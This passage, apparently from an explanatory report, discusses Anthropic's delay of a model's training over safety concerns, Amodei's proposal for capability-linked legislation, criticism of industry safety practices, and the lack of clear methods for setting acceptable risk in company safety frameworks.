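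Anthropic's pause is weaker evidence that such delays can work across the industry. The company sets the standard and decides when it has met it, although it has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate". A company that waits alone may also lose ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

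Amodei's answer is legislation, and one option he proposes would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He prefers this to limiting computing power because it gives companies an incentive to build safer models, much like the one Clifford saw in better safeguards. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. Clifford's post doesn't discuss rival companies or countries, or who would enforce a delay.

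It also doesn't define "sufficiently dangerous" or say how reliable a safeguard would have to be. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which commonly set capability thresholds and list possible responses, including delayed release. But Bengio and colleagues found that the field still had no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking a model's capabilities to a level of risk.
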